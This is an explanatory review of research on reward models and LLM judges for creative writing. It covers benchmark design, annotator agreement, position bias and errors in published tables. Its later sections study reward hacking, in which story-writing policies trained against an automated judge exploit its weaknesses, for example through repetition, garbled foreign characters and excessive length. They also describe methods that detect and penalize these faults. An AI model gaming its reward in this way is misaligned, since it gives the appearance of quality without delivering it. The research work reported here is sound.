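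Marco and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the 101 profiles into two clusters without information about who the readers were. Most of the lay readers were in one cluster and most of the critics and professional writers were in the other. The creative writing students were split between the two. Predictions for the mainly lay cluster relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those for the mainly expert cluster relied more on range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and shifts of mood. The human stories that experts favored were also less cheerful than the machine-written ones and had less smooth transitions between sentences.

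The weakness of this result is that each group judged different texts. No critic rated the students' synopses, and no business student read the *New Yorker* stories. A feature can predict preferences only if it varies among the texts being judged, so the groups' profiles may differ partly because their texts did. The synopses, for example, are about 80 words long, which leaves little room for shifts of mood. The MFA experiment doesn't have this problem, because both groups judged the same pairs, and their preferences still differed. It supports the claim that preferences differ with training, but not the particular features that Marco and colleagues associate with each group.

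### Experts who agree

Psychologists have long relied on agreement among experts to measure creativity. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which treats a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges, working independently, agree that it is. The judges know the field, but nobody gives them a definition of creativity or trains them to agree. They see the works in random order and rate them relative to one another rather than to an ideal. When Amabile had judges rate collages and short poems, the reliability of their ratings was commonly above 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Fein and colleagues cite this work in defense of LitBench.

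That reliability belongs to the panel's average, however, and says less about any two judges. If the ratings of two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.2 have a joint reliability of 0.71. For choices between two options, κ can roughly stand in for the correlation, which gives a reliability of 0.68 for three trained readers at κ = 0.41 and 0.62 for 19 general readers at κ = 0.08. The larger panel therefore measures its own group's preference almost as reliably as the small trained panel, even though two general readers barely agree more often than chance. Collecting more votes would reduce the noise in each group's average but would not bring the two averages closer together.

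Amabile's method is compatible with a split between trained and general readers, because the researcher decides who counts as a suitable judge before the rating starts. Her materials also came mostly from amateurs, whose work varies widely in quality, and people agree more easily about such work than about two competent excerpts.

For *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) had literary scholars with doctorates answer 15 questions about each of several Spanish microfictions (stories of at most 300 words) without knowing who wrote them. The scholars' answers were fairly consistent and seemed to favor the more experienced authors, but the sample was small.

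The same researchers object to a well-known study in which ordinary readers preferred machine-written poems to classic ones. About 90% of those readers seldom read poetry, so the researchers argue that the study favored poems that were easy to read over deeper ones. A literary publisher could reasonably accept that argument, but it matters less to a chatbot company because most of its users seldom read poetry either.

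### Learning from experts' edits

A developer who wants a reward model to reflect trained writers' taste has to pay them for their judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA readers $75 for every ten quality comparisons. At that rate, one expert judgment on each of LitBench's 43,827 training pairs would cost about $330,000.

Edits are a cheaper source of comparisons, because each revised paragraph can be paired with its original. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, started with 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and revised by professional writers, who made about eight edits to each. They treated the revised version as better and also used scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraph before and after editing. They trained the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on 1,000 of these examples. The best version uses ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes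 text but doesn't generate it.

They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections, where it averaged 74.3%. That average hides a wide spread:

| Collection | What the pairs contain | Who judged | WQRM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine prose | Experts | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Longer texts, some human and some machine | Experts | 80.6% |
| LAMP test set | Machine drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% |
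| Style Mimic | Two human passages | Experts | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Two chatbot answers | Crowd | 51.0% |

Much of WQRM's success comes from telling human prose from machine prose. Pangram, which only detects machine text, averaged 65% on the same test. Where both passages were human, OpenAI's o1, with no special training, scored 68.7%, about as well as WQRM. General models did poorly on pairs that mixed human and machine prose. GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, below chance, because it tended to choose machine prose over human prose.

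WQRM predicted the crowd's votes no better than chance. This could be because experts and the crowd want different things, or because the crowd's votes are too noisy to predict. No model in the comparison reached 60% accuracy on them, which suggests that noise or indifference is at least part of the reason.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also tested WQRM on new writing. A fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, covering literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random edit and the edit that WQRM scored highest. They ranked the highest-scoring edit best, at 1.58 on average, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with WQRM in 66% of comparisons overall. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when its two scores differed by half a point or less, and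 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer can therefore give some weight to how far apart two scores are, as well as to which is higher.

Like LitBench's reward model, WQRM may work better for selecting finished texts than as a training reward. It was also trained on only one kind of improvement, the removal of clichés, padding and over-explanation from machine drafts. To make it recognize excellent human writing, the researchers had to add 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. These scores reflect the writers' reputations, since nobody compared the paragraphs. The fine-tuned excerpts in the MFA experiment had lost most of the usual machine habits, yet trained readers still had firm preferences about them. A reward built from edits to ordinary machine drafts might be of little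 use for judging such texts.

### Scoring for a particular reader

The limit derived from κ applies only to a model that has no information about the reader. If much of the disagreement is stable taste, a model with that information can exceed the limit, and the simplest way to find out what a reader wants is to ask. Jia and colleagues built reward models that take the user's criteria as an extra input, so the same story can score well for someone who wants brevity and badly for one who wants detail.

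To create training data, the researchers showed GPT-4o pairs of answers from LMArena and had it write separate criteria favoring each answer. The criteria favoring the answers users chose were no different in kind from those favoring the answers they rejected. Reward models trained on this data picked the answer that fit the supplied criteria 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. Ordinary reward models, which were given no criteria, matched users' actual votes at most 69% of the time.

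The gap between 97% and 69% is weak evidence about taste. GPT-4o wrote each criterion while looking at the answers, so the model given that criterion only had to recognize a difference it already described. The 97% also covers all topics together, and creative writing made up 18% of the requests. The method needs readers who can state what they like, but the r/WritingPrompts votes that Spangher and colleagues studied contained information that 144 written criteria missed.

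Readers' reviews can replace stated criteria. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to condense reviews by 780 people on the book-rating site Goodreads into profiles covering plot, characters, language, world and theme. For each chapter of 163 novels, Gemini wrote five versions aimed at different profiles. The researchers ranked the versions by how well they suited a given profile and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. The model uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but its score depends on the profile as well as the text.

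Ten annotators checked samples of the rankings and agreed with one another 81% of the time, which supports the rankings as judgements of how well each version fits a written profile. The Goodreads reviewers never read the new versions, so whether the profiles capture what they would enjoy is untested. A separate pilot with ten participants and eight books suggests that readers' preferences depend on more than style. Changing only the style raised average satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51, while adding scenes, feeling and detail to suit the reader raised it to 4.27.

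*PREFINE* (2025) uses a person's past story ratings to produce written feedback on a draft rather than a score. A language model summarizes the ratings as a description of the reader, and a second prompt tells a model to play that reader and suggest improvements. The method requires past ratings, which a new user doesn't have.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A developer who knows nothing about individual readers can still try to predict how divided they will be. Siththaranjan and colleagues' model gives each text an average score and a spread, which describes scores clustered around a single peak. It cannot represent the two peaks that form when half of readers love a story and half detest it.

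In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from image generators. Their model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this for one text gives a set of scores, which can form several clusters. Compared against repeated human annotations, the scores formed more clusters for texts that people disagreed about more. The model can be trained on ordinary comparisons without knowing who voted, but a single verdict per pair gives little direct information about how others would have voted. The benchmarks cover chat, mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety, but not fiction.

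One proposed use is to rank answers by a cautious estimate near the lower end of the range. This makes sense for medical advice, but with stories it would favor one that nobody dislikes over one that some readers love.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several weighted reward models, chosen so that if 60% of annotators prefer one text, models carrying 60% of the total weight score it higher. The set can be small because, as in an opinion poll, a small random sample approximates the whole group. The share of k randomly chosen annotators who prefer a text differs from the true share by an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators typically come within ten percentage points. Finding a suitable set is harder, because nobody sees an annotator's complete preferences, and the researchers prove that no efficient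 algorithm can find a perfect set in general unless P = NP. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, each trained on the remaining errors. In their tests, the resulting sets matched the annotators' splits better than the best possible single score.

The method needs several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them. It can't recover the real groups, because many different mixtures of readers would produce the same splits. Halpern and colleagues suggest story writing as one application. They would train a separate policy on each reward model and divide requests among the policies in proportion to the weights. If 60% of readers want horror and 40% want comedy, the stories would roughly match that mix instead of all being horror. But a reader who wants comedy would still get horror 60% of the time, unless the system let that reader choose.

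## WritingPreferenceBench: judging stories once the errors are removed

Many tests of reward models ask the model to choose between two answers, one of which contains a factual mistake, ignores an instruction or gives unsafe advice. The model can pick the better answer by noticing the fault. According to *Beyond Correctness*, reward models reach 95% accuracy on such tasks in RewardBench, a widely used test. The paper introduces WritingPreferenceBench, in which a model must choose between two pieces of writing that are both meant to be free of such faults. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, and M-A-P, a non-profit research community, released it in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

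### Making the pairs

Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from martial-arts fiction to product manuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked and revised. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

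Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining responses after eight hours of training. A score of 3 means original work fit for publication, 2 means competent but predictable, 1 means formulaic, and 0 means unusable. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for confounding differences such as length. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, all machine-written.

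The two-of-three condition excludes very few pairs. If three people each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them must agree, even if they all choose at random. A pair can fail the condition only when there are tied scores, so most of the filtering comes from the one-point gap. *Beyond Correctness* does not report agreement among the annotators, so it is hard to know how well even a perfect judge could do.

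Some objective differences between the paired texts probably remain. Under the scoring guide, annotators consider grammar and whether a response meets every constraint in the prompt, and they may give a score of 1 to a response written in the wrong language. The median score for losing texts in Chinese was 1.

The winning English texts are also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the losing ones, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. The winners' lengths vary three times as much, with a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593. WritingPreferenceBench interprets this as a sign that good writing varies in length while mediocre writing is formulaic. It could equally mean that the length check let through a group of very long winners. A baseline that always picks the longer text would show how well length alone predicts the winner, but the paper doesn't include one.

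Stories are a minority of the benchmark. The number of English pairs in each genre can be inferred from the LLM judges' scores, because each published percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct choices. The scores fit 321 pairs of fiction, 242 of functional documents such as résumés and meeting minutes, 227 of promotional writing, 205 of internet humor, 128 of non-fiction, 29 of role play, 25 of poetry and 23 of scripts, which add up to exactly 1,200. An overall English score therefore depends more on functional documents and promotional writing combined than on fiction.

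### What the 81.8% rests on

The researchers tested four standard reward models (which output only a number), three generative reward models (which reason first), and 14 LLM judges. They report mean accuracies of 52.7% for the standard models and 53.9% for the LLM judges, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They compare these with 81.8% for generative reward models and suggest that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning.

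| Model | English | Chinese | English fiction | English role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models, mean of 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, the best of those 4 in English | 62.6% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 44.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, generative | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% | 37.9% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, generative | 62.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 65.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 81.8% | 73.3% | 89.6% | 65.5% |
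| LLM judges, mean of 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 72.4% |

The 81.8% is one model's English score, whereas the figures for the other groups are averages over many models and both languages. Averaged the same way, the three generative models score about 65%, and the two besides RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B average 58%. RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason, matches the English score of the larger of those two.

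The tables also contain apparent errors. AceMath-7B, a reward model built for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, and the same average. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely, so someone probably copied a row. The researchers use the Skywork row to argue that making a standard reward model larger doesn't help. The best model's row also shows 85.9% on English scripts, but 19 correct out of 23 is 82.6% and 20 correct is 87.0%.

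*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B at 59.8% on the English pairs, 22 points below the original 81.8%. Its fiction score is 60.0%, down from 89.6%. The paper presents a rival reward model, which scored 63.2%, so the comparison could be biased, but its figure for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, 57.4%, is close to the original 56.8%. With 1,200 pairs the standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain a 22-point difference. Until someone reproduces the 81.8%, it is weak support for any theory of how models judge writing.

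The order of the two texts could explain part of the difference. Suppose a judge decides half of the pairs on merit, with 60% accuracy, and picks whichever text comes first in the other half. It will score 80% if the better text always comes first, 30% if it always comes second, and 55% if the order is random. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the order changed this model's accuracy by 12 points on a test of instruction following, and another judge's accuracy from 75.8% to 29.6% on a similar test. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't describe checking whether the order affected its results.

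### Swings between genres

*Beyond Correctness* presents large differences between genres as evidence that models have learned brittle rules of thumb. One example is AceMath-7B, which scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry (2 of 11 pairs) and 61.5% on Chinese role play (8 of 13). With 11 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so much of this difference could be luck.

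The evidence is stronger for English scripts. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and three of them got only 4 of 23 pairs right. Someone guessing at random would do that badly about once in 800 attempts, so the judges seem to share a preference for the scripts that the annotators rejected. But 13 of the 14 scored above 50% on the Chinese scripts, which suggests that the cause is the particular English pairs rather than script-writing in general.

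The role-play results are almost useless for judging any single model. Of the 21 models, 20 got between 11 and 19 of the 29 English pairs right, a range that guessing would usually produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21. One guesser would get 21 or more right about 1.2% of the time, but if 21 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do so is over 20%. Each item is also a single response, so the test doesn't measure whether a character stays consistent over a long conversation.

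### Newer judges

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 263 of the pairs, in both languages. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and recorded how often a judge picked the same position both times, which meant choosing a different text each time. The models included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 but not the frontier models of late 2026, which may do better.

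A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% there. If a is its average accuracy and f is the share of pairs on which it contradicts itself, then, ignoring ties and failed answers, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

(a − f/2) / (1 − f).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Judge | Accuracy | Contradicted itself | Accuracy on remaining pairs |
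|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall accuracy for different reasons. Kimi-K2.6 gives stable verdicts that often differ from the annotators'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicts itself on most pairs, but it agrees with the annotators fairly often on the rest, which number only about 100. A developer could still use DeepSeek-V4-Flash by showing it each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts, as Xu and colleagues do when they label training pairs with their own judge.

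Giving the judges a rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 4.6 points, and no other judge's changed by more than 1.4 points. Rubrics helped far more on research reports, where the criteria are more explicit.

### Does reasoning help a judge?

In LitBench, the generative reward model became less accurate when it reasoned before giving its verdict. *Beyond Correctness* attributes the success of its best reward model to reasoning, but finds almost no correlation between reasoning and accuracy among its LLM judges (r = 0.08).

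Neither comparison in *Beyond Correctness* isolates the effect of reasoning. All three generative reward models reason, yet their English scores range from 57% to 82%, so reasoning can't explain the differences among them. Among the LLM judges, the researchers classed DeepSeek-R1 as a model without special reasoning abilities, although its developers trained it specifically to reason. This grouping alone makes the near-zero correlation hard to interpret.

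A cleaner test compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on creative writing by 2.3 points, less than the standard error of about 3 points for a score on 263 pairs. Across all their tasks, reasoning lowered its average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a gain of about 10 points for small Qwen3 models, but on RewardBench, where many of the losing answers contain errors. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), models rated the creativity of images, and reasoning did not bring their ratings closer to human ones. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps a judge find mistakes more than it helps with taste, though images and stories may differ.

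The conflict with LitBench could have several causes:

- **Training method.** LitBench's judge imitated explanations by GPT-4.1, many of which defended wrong verdicts. Reinforcement learning, which developers used for the RM-R1 models, rewards reasoning that leads to the right verdict.
- **Labels.** The annotators of WritingPreferenceBench applied written criteria, which a judge can also work through in writing. Reddit voters had no such criteria.
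- **Familiarity.** Fein and colleagues trained their judges on Reddit pairs and tested them on more Reddit pairs. None of the RM-R1 models had trained on WritingPreferenceBench, and reasoning may matter more on unfamiliar material.
- **A faulty result.** If the 59.8% from Xu and colleagues is right, reasoning gives no clear advantage on WritingPreferenceBench, and there is little conflict left to explain.

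The last explanation currently has the most evidence. Training raised the LitBench accuracy of Wei and colleagues' criteria-writing judge by 12 points, but they report no version trained on the same LitBench pairs without criteria. The result is therefore not a clear counterexample, since the gain could come from training on those pairs rather than from writing criteria.

To separate these causes, researchers could train one base model on the same story pairs in three ways: to give a verdict immediately, to imitate another model's explanations first, and to reason under reinforcement learning. They would then test all three versions on both benchmarks, showing each pair in both orders. The reasoning version should beat the immediate-verdict version on both benchmarks if the training method is the cause, but only on WritingPreferenceBench if the labels are. Training a second set of judges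 on unrelated chat data would show whether familiarity matters.

Whether a story comes from a reasoning model also affects how judges rate it. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people and a group of LLM judges compared stories by reasoning models with stories by models that don't reason. The people gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models, while the LLM judges preferred them in 98.3% of pairs. Some of that gap arises because the human figure counts individual votes and the LLM figure counts group verdicts. But if each person independently had a 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story, a majority of seven would choose it only about 61% of the time. The researchers had tuned the LLM judges to match human ratings of earlier stories, but this did not guarantee that they would agree with people about new ones.

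### StoryRMB: picking one story out of four

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test made up entirely of stories. Each of its 1,133 items has one preferred story and three rejected ones for the same premise, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, the best existing model in the main comparison, scored 66.3%. WQRM, the reward model trained on professional writers' edits, scored 24%.

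The labels come from two procedures. In 624 items, language models wrote all four stories and four other language models judged them by giving scores. The judges disagreed strongly on 230 of these items, so human annotators ranked those stories. For the other 394, annotators checked the judges' ranking, which was kept if they couldn't decide.

Each of the remaining 509 items includes a human story from r/WritingPrompts, which the researchers assumed was the best of the four. They asked annotators only to confirm this. They started with 600 such items and dropped the 91 that annotators were unsure about. That accounts for all 600, so no annotator preferred a machine's story in any of them. Such unanimity is suspicious, because general readers in other studies have often preferred machine prose.

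An appendix shows how much these procedures matter. Xia and colleagues tried an established method in which a language model scores each story. The method picked the preferred story in 94% of the machine-only items and 54% of the items that included a human story. The 94% partly reflects agreement among language models, since they produced the initial ranking in most of the machine-only items. The average of the two figures, weighted by the number of items, is about 76%, above the 66.3% that the paper gives as the best existing score.

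Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. The version based on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%, up from 53.5% for the untrained model. About 6,000 of the pairs compare human stories by readership on Douban, a Chinese site. Another 30,000 pair a human story with a version that a language model deliberately damaged, for instance by spoiling the ending. In 10,000 more, two language models continued the same story, and the winner was the continuation by the only model that had seen the human one. In the remaining 54,000 or so, language models wrote both stories and another language model usually chose the winner.

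The researchers first trained the model only to prefer human stories to machine ones, and its accuracy on StoryRMB was below 30%. They suggest that it learned superficial signs of human writing. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that reliably recognized human prose would have got all 509 items with a human story right and scored at least 45%. The final model still seems to favor signs of human writing. The stories it selects mix very short and very long sentences, a pattern typical of human prose, even more than the benchmark's preferred stories do.

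A separate test gives better evidence for StoryReward because people ranked the stories themselves instead of confirming a machine ranking. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked them, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked a story, StoryReward's pick was the worse one less than 30% of the time.

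### Comparing accuracies across benchmarks

A score of 66% on StoryRMB may be a better result than 73% on LitBench. A judge that picks the wrong story out of four has ranked at least one rival above the preferred story, but it may have ranked the other two below it. GPT-4o's 66.3% on StoryRMB could therefore correspond to a pairwise accuracy anywhere from 66.3% to 88.8% (66.3 + 33.7 × 2/3).

The choice of pairs also affects the score. WritingPreferenceBench requires a gap of one point on a four-level scale, while LitBench requires the winner to lead by a quarter of its own upvotes. Widening either gap would probably raise most judges' scores without making the judges better. Procedures for handling order also differ. Li and colleagues tested their judges on LitBench's 2,480 pairs in both orders and averaged the 4,960 verdicts, so a judge gains nothing by favoring one position.

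DeepSeek-R1 picks the winner in 71% of LitBench pairs but only 41% of the English fiction pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. Random guessing would score 50% on either test. LitBench uses Reddit votes on amateur stories, while WritingPreferenceBench uses trained annotators' judgments of machine-written ones. The tests also follow different procedures, so the scores alone can't show which difference explains the gap.

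## Training a story writer against a reward, and what it learns to exploit

WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB test judges on existing stories. When a judge supplies the reward in training, the policy keeps writing new stories, and any weakness in the judge can shape them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to keep such training useful for longer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 1,300 steps to write short stories, without human feedback or a stronger model to learn from. The judge was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B.

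This can work only if the model can recognize stories that are better than the ones it usually writes. To check, the researchers had Qwen3-4B write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair, and pick the overall winner. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to single drafts more than half the time, even with only two stories to pick from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

They also worked out when a model's own judgement leads to improvement. Define the gap as the average quality gained when the judge picks one of two drafts, compared with picking at random. It factors as

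gap = μ · ν,

where μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Now let a story's reward be its chance of beating another draft, and let a KL penalty of weight β keep each update close to the current policy. One small update then raises average quality by about

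gap / (2β).

Improvement stops when all drafts are equally good or when the judge can't tell them apart. If the policy finds stories that exploit the judge's errors, ν can become negative, and each update then makes the stories worse. GRPO only approximates this ideal update, so the formula explains the method without guaranteeing its results.

### From thirteen criteria to one reward

Motwani and colleagues use a rubric of 13 criteria, which they specified by hand and ordered like a course in writing. It starts with following the prompt, a coherent plot, and characters with believable motives. Tension, showing instead of telling, emotion, subtle themes and pacing come next, then atmosphere, dialogue, openings and endings, narrative voice, and finally originality. Training starts with only the first criterion and adds another every 100 steps.

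1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt. The 200 training prompts came from Qwen3-4B, which read existing short stories and wrote prompts that could have produced them.
2. The frozen judge compares the stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so with all 13 criteria active there are 364 comparisons per prompt.
3. On each criterion, a story's score is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
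4. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
5. GRPO updates the policy with the resulting rewards.

At step 250, for example, three criteria are active. A story that beats six of the seven others in its group on character, three on plot and four on following the prompt scores ½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7 ≈ 0.68. The group's average is always 0.5, because every win is another story's loss, so this story is 0.18 above average.

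Because early criteria stay in the reward, following the prompt receives about 20% of the total weight over the 1,300 steps, while originality, which is added at step 1,200, receives about 4%.

The researchers chose 100 steps per criterion after training models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Training too long on one criterion alone, even a sensible one such as a coherent plot, therefore makes the stories worse.

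A judge that marks each story from 0 to 1 may eventually give nearly every story a high mark, which leaves little difference for the policy to learn from. Comparing stories in pairs prevents this, because the judge must prefer one of the two. However, the judge only compares stories from the same group, so it doesn't penalize a fault that all eight stories share.

### What the training improved

The main baseline is Rubrics as Rewards, in which a judge gives each story one score for the whole rubric, which stays the same throughout. Motwani and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. The percentages below show how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story to one by the untrained Qwen3-4B. The last column shows the average mark GPT-5.2 gave each model's stories on a benchmark that requires them to include ten given elements; the untrained model scored 77.0.

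| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, one score per story | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Criteria added in stages, one score per story | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Full method | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| Full method with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% | 78.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the pairwise comparisons. Adding the criteria in stages raises the score by another four points on FictionBench and one on Creative Writing v3, but the LechMazur score falls slightly. For FictionBench, GPT-5.2 judges 40 pairs of stories seven times each. Repeated verdicts on one pair are not independent, so the standard error could be as high as seven points, and the four-point difference may be chance.

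Motwani and colleagues also tried three random orders for the criteria. These had win rates of 74%, 80% and 81% on FictionBench, so the progression from basics to style doesn't seem to matter. On Creative Writing v3, the same three orders had win rates ranging from 51% to 72%.

Direct win rates are easier to interpret than the Elo ratings from Creative Writing v3, which also depend on margins of victory. The case for adding criteria in stages looks stronger in the Elo ratings, where the untrained model is set at 1,000, the full method reaches 1,577, and the pairwise version with a fixed rubric reaches 1,195. Under the usual Elo formula, a 577-point lead means winning more than 96% of comparisons, but the full method won 69% against the untrained model. One of the random orders has the highest rating, 1,638, but beat the untrained model only 51% of the time.

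The full method did less well with judges other than GPT-5.2. On Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's 65% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 59% of the time. When Claude graded each story separately against the benchmark's rubric, the full method scored 40.0, slightly below the untrained model's 40.8.

The KL penalty removed almost all of the gain on FictionBench. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' decision to train without one, though a smaller penalty might have removed less of it.

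On medical questions, by contrast, the staged criteria without pairwise comparisons achieved nearly all of the full method's gain (13.4 points against 14.6). Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score an answer on its own for something like listing a drug's side effects, but needs a second story for comparison when it assesses a plot.

### The human study

Three professional annotators, all native English speakers with creative writing experience, each compared 500 pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from the trained model and the other from the untrained Qwen3-4B. The annotators did not know which was which, and the stories appeared in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

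All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and any two agreed on 76.8% to 84.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.548. That is far above the 0.08 that Chakrabarty and colleagues found among general readers, perhaps because the difference between these two models was easier to see. The annotators also chose the better story on six qualities. The trained model did best on creativity (66.5%) and worst on coherence (61.5%).

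This is good evidence that training improved the model. It doesn't show that the new method is better than a fixed rubric, because the annotators didn't compare the two. Only LLMs judged that comparison, and GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's stories 71.4% of the time.

GPT-5.2 preferred Qwen3-4B's stories to Qwen3-8B's only 12% of the time before Qwen3-4B was trained, and 40% of the time afterward. The trained model still did worse than an untrained model twice its size.

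### Repetition and foreign characters

Under the fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate on FictionBench did not consistently improve. The stories also developed faults that can be detected without literary judgement, such as repeated n-grams (sequences of consecutive words). On a measure of this repetition, the untrained model scored 11.51, the model trained on a fixed rubric 13.58, and the model trained with the full method 7.52.

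Some fixed-rubric stories also contained foreign-script characters in the middle of English sentences. In one, a sentence about a reporter's career in small-town news breaks off into stray symbols, then continues with lost heirlooms and missing cats. A human editor would object to this, but a judge that combines 13 criteria into one score can overlook it.

Motwani and colleagues attribute the lower repetition to both the staged criteria and the pairwise comparisons, but their repetition figures leave out the version with a fixed rubric and pairwise comparisons, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They report that without the stages, the policy's word choices became predictable much sooner, which is an early sign of the loss of variety across stories.

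### Penalties that change during training

A fixed rubric can only penalize faults that its writers foresaw. Baldo and colleagues instead look for new faults while training is under way. Their experiment, described earlier, used the reward model from LitBench, and they subtract penalties from its score:

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalized faults in the story).

Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each beat its group's average. It must find a fault in the high-scoring stories that makes them worse for a reader, and describe it precisely enough for a judge to detect it in a single story. The fault must appear in stories from at least two prompts. A further check rejects any proposal that overlaps with an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty is added each time.

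A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new story for all the faults on the list. If a fault disappears from the sampled stories, its penalty is dropped. The search runs in the background, so training doesn't have to stop for it.

The penalty works only while some stories avoid the fault, because GRPO compares the 16 stories written for one prompt with each other. If half of them have a repetitive epilogue, the 0.5 penalty lowers those eight by 0.25 relative to the group average and raises the other eight by 0.25. If all 16 have one, the average falls by 0.5 too, and the update is the same as if there were no penalty. The system therefore needs to detect a fault before it spreads to every story.

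The list below gives the training step at which each penalty for stories was introduced. The fault itself began earlier.

| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 15 | Garbled text, including foreign characters |
| 25, 30, 45 | Excessive length, with repeated confrontations and epilogues |
| 40 | Stakes of cosmic size |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogues that restate the theme |
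| 55 | Characters who lecture each other on philosophy |
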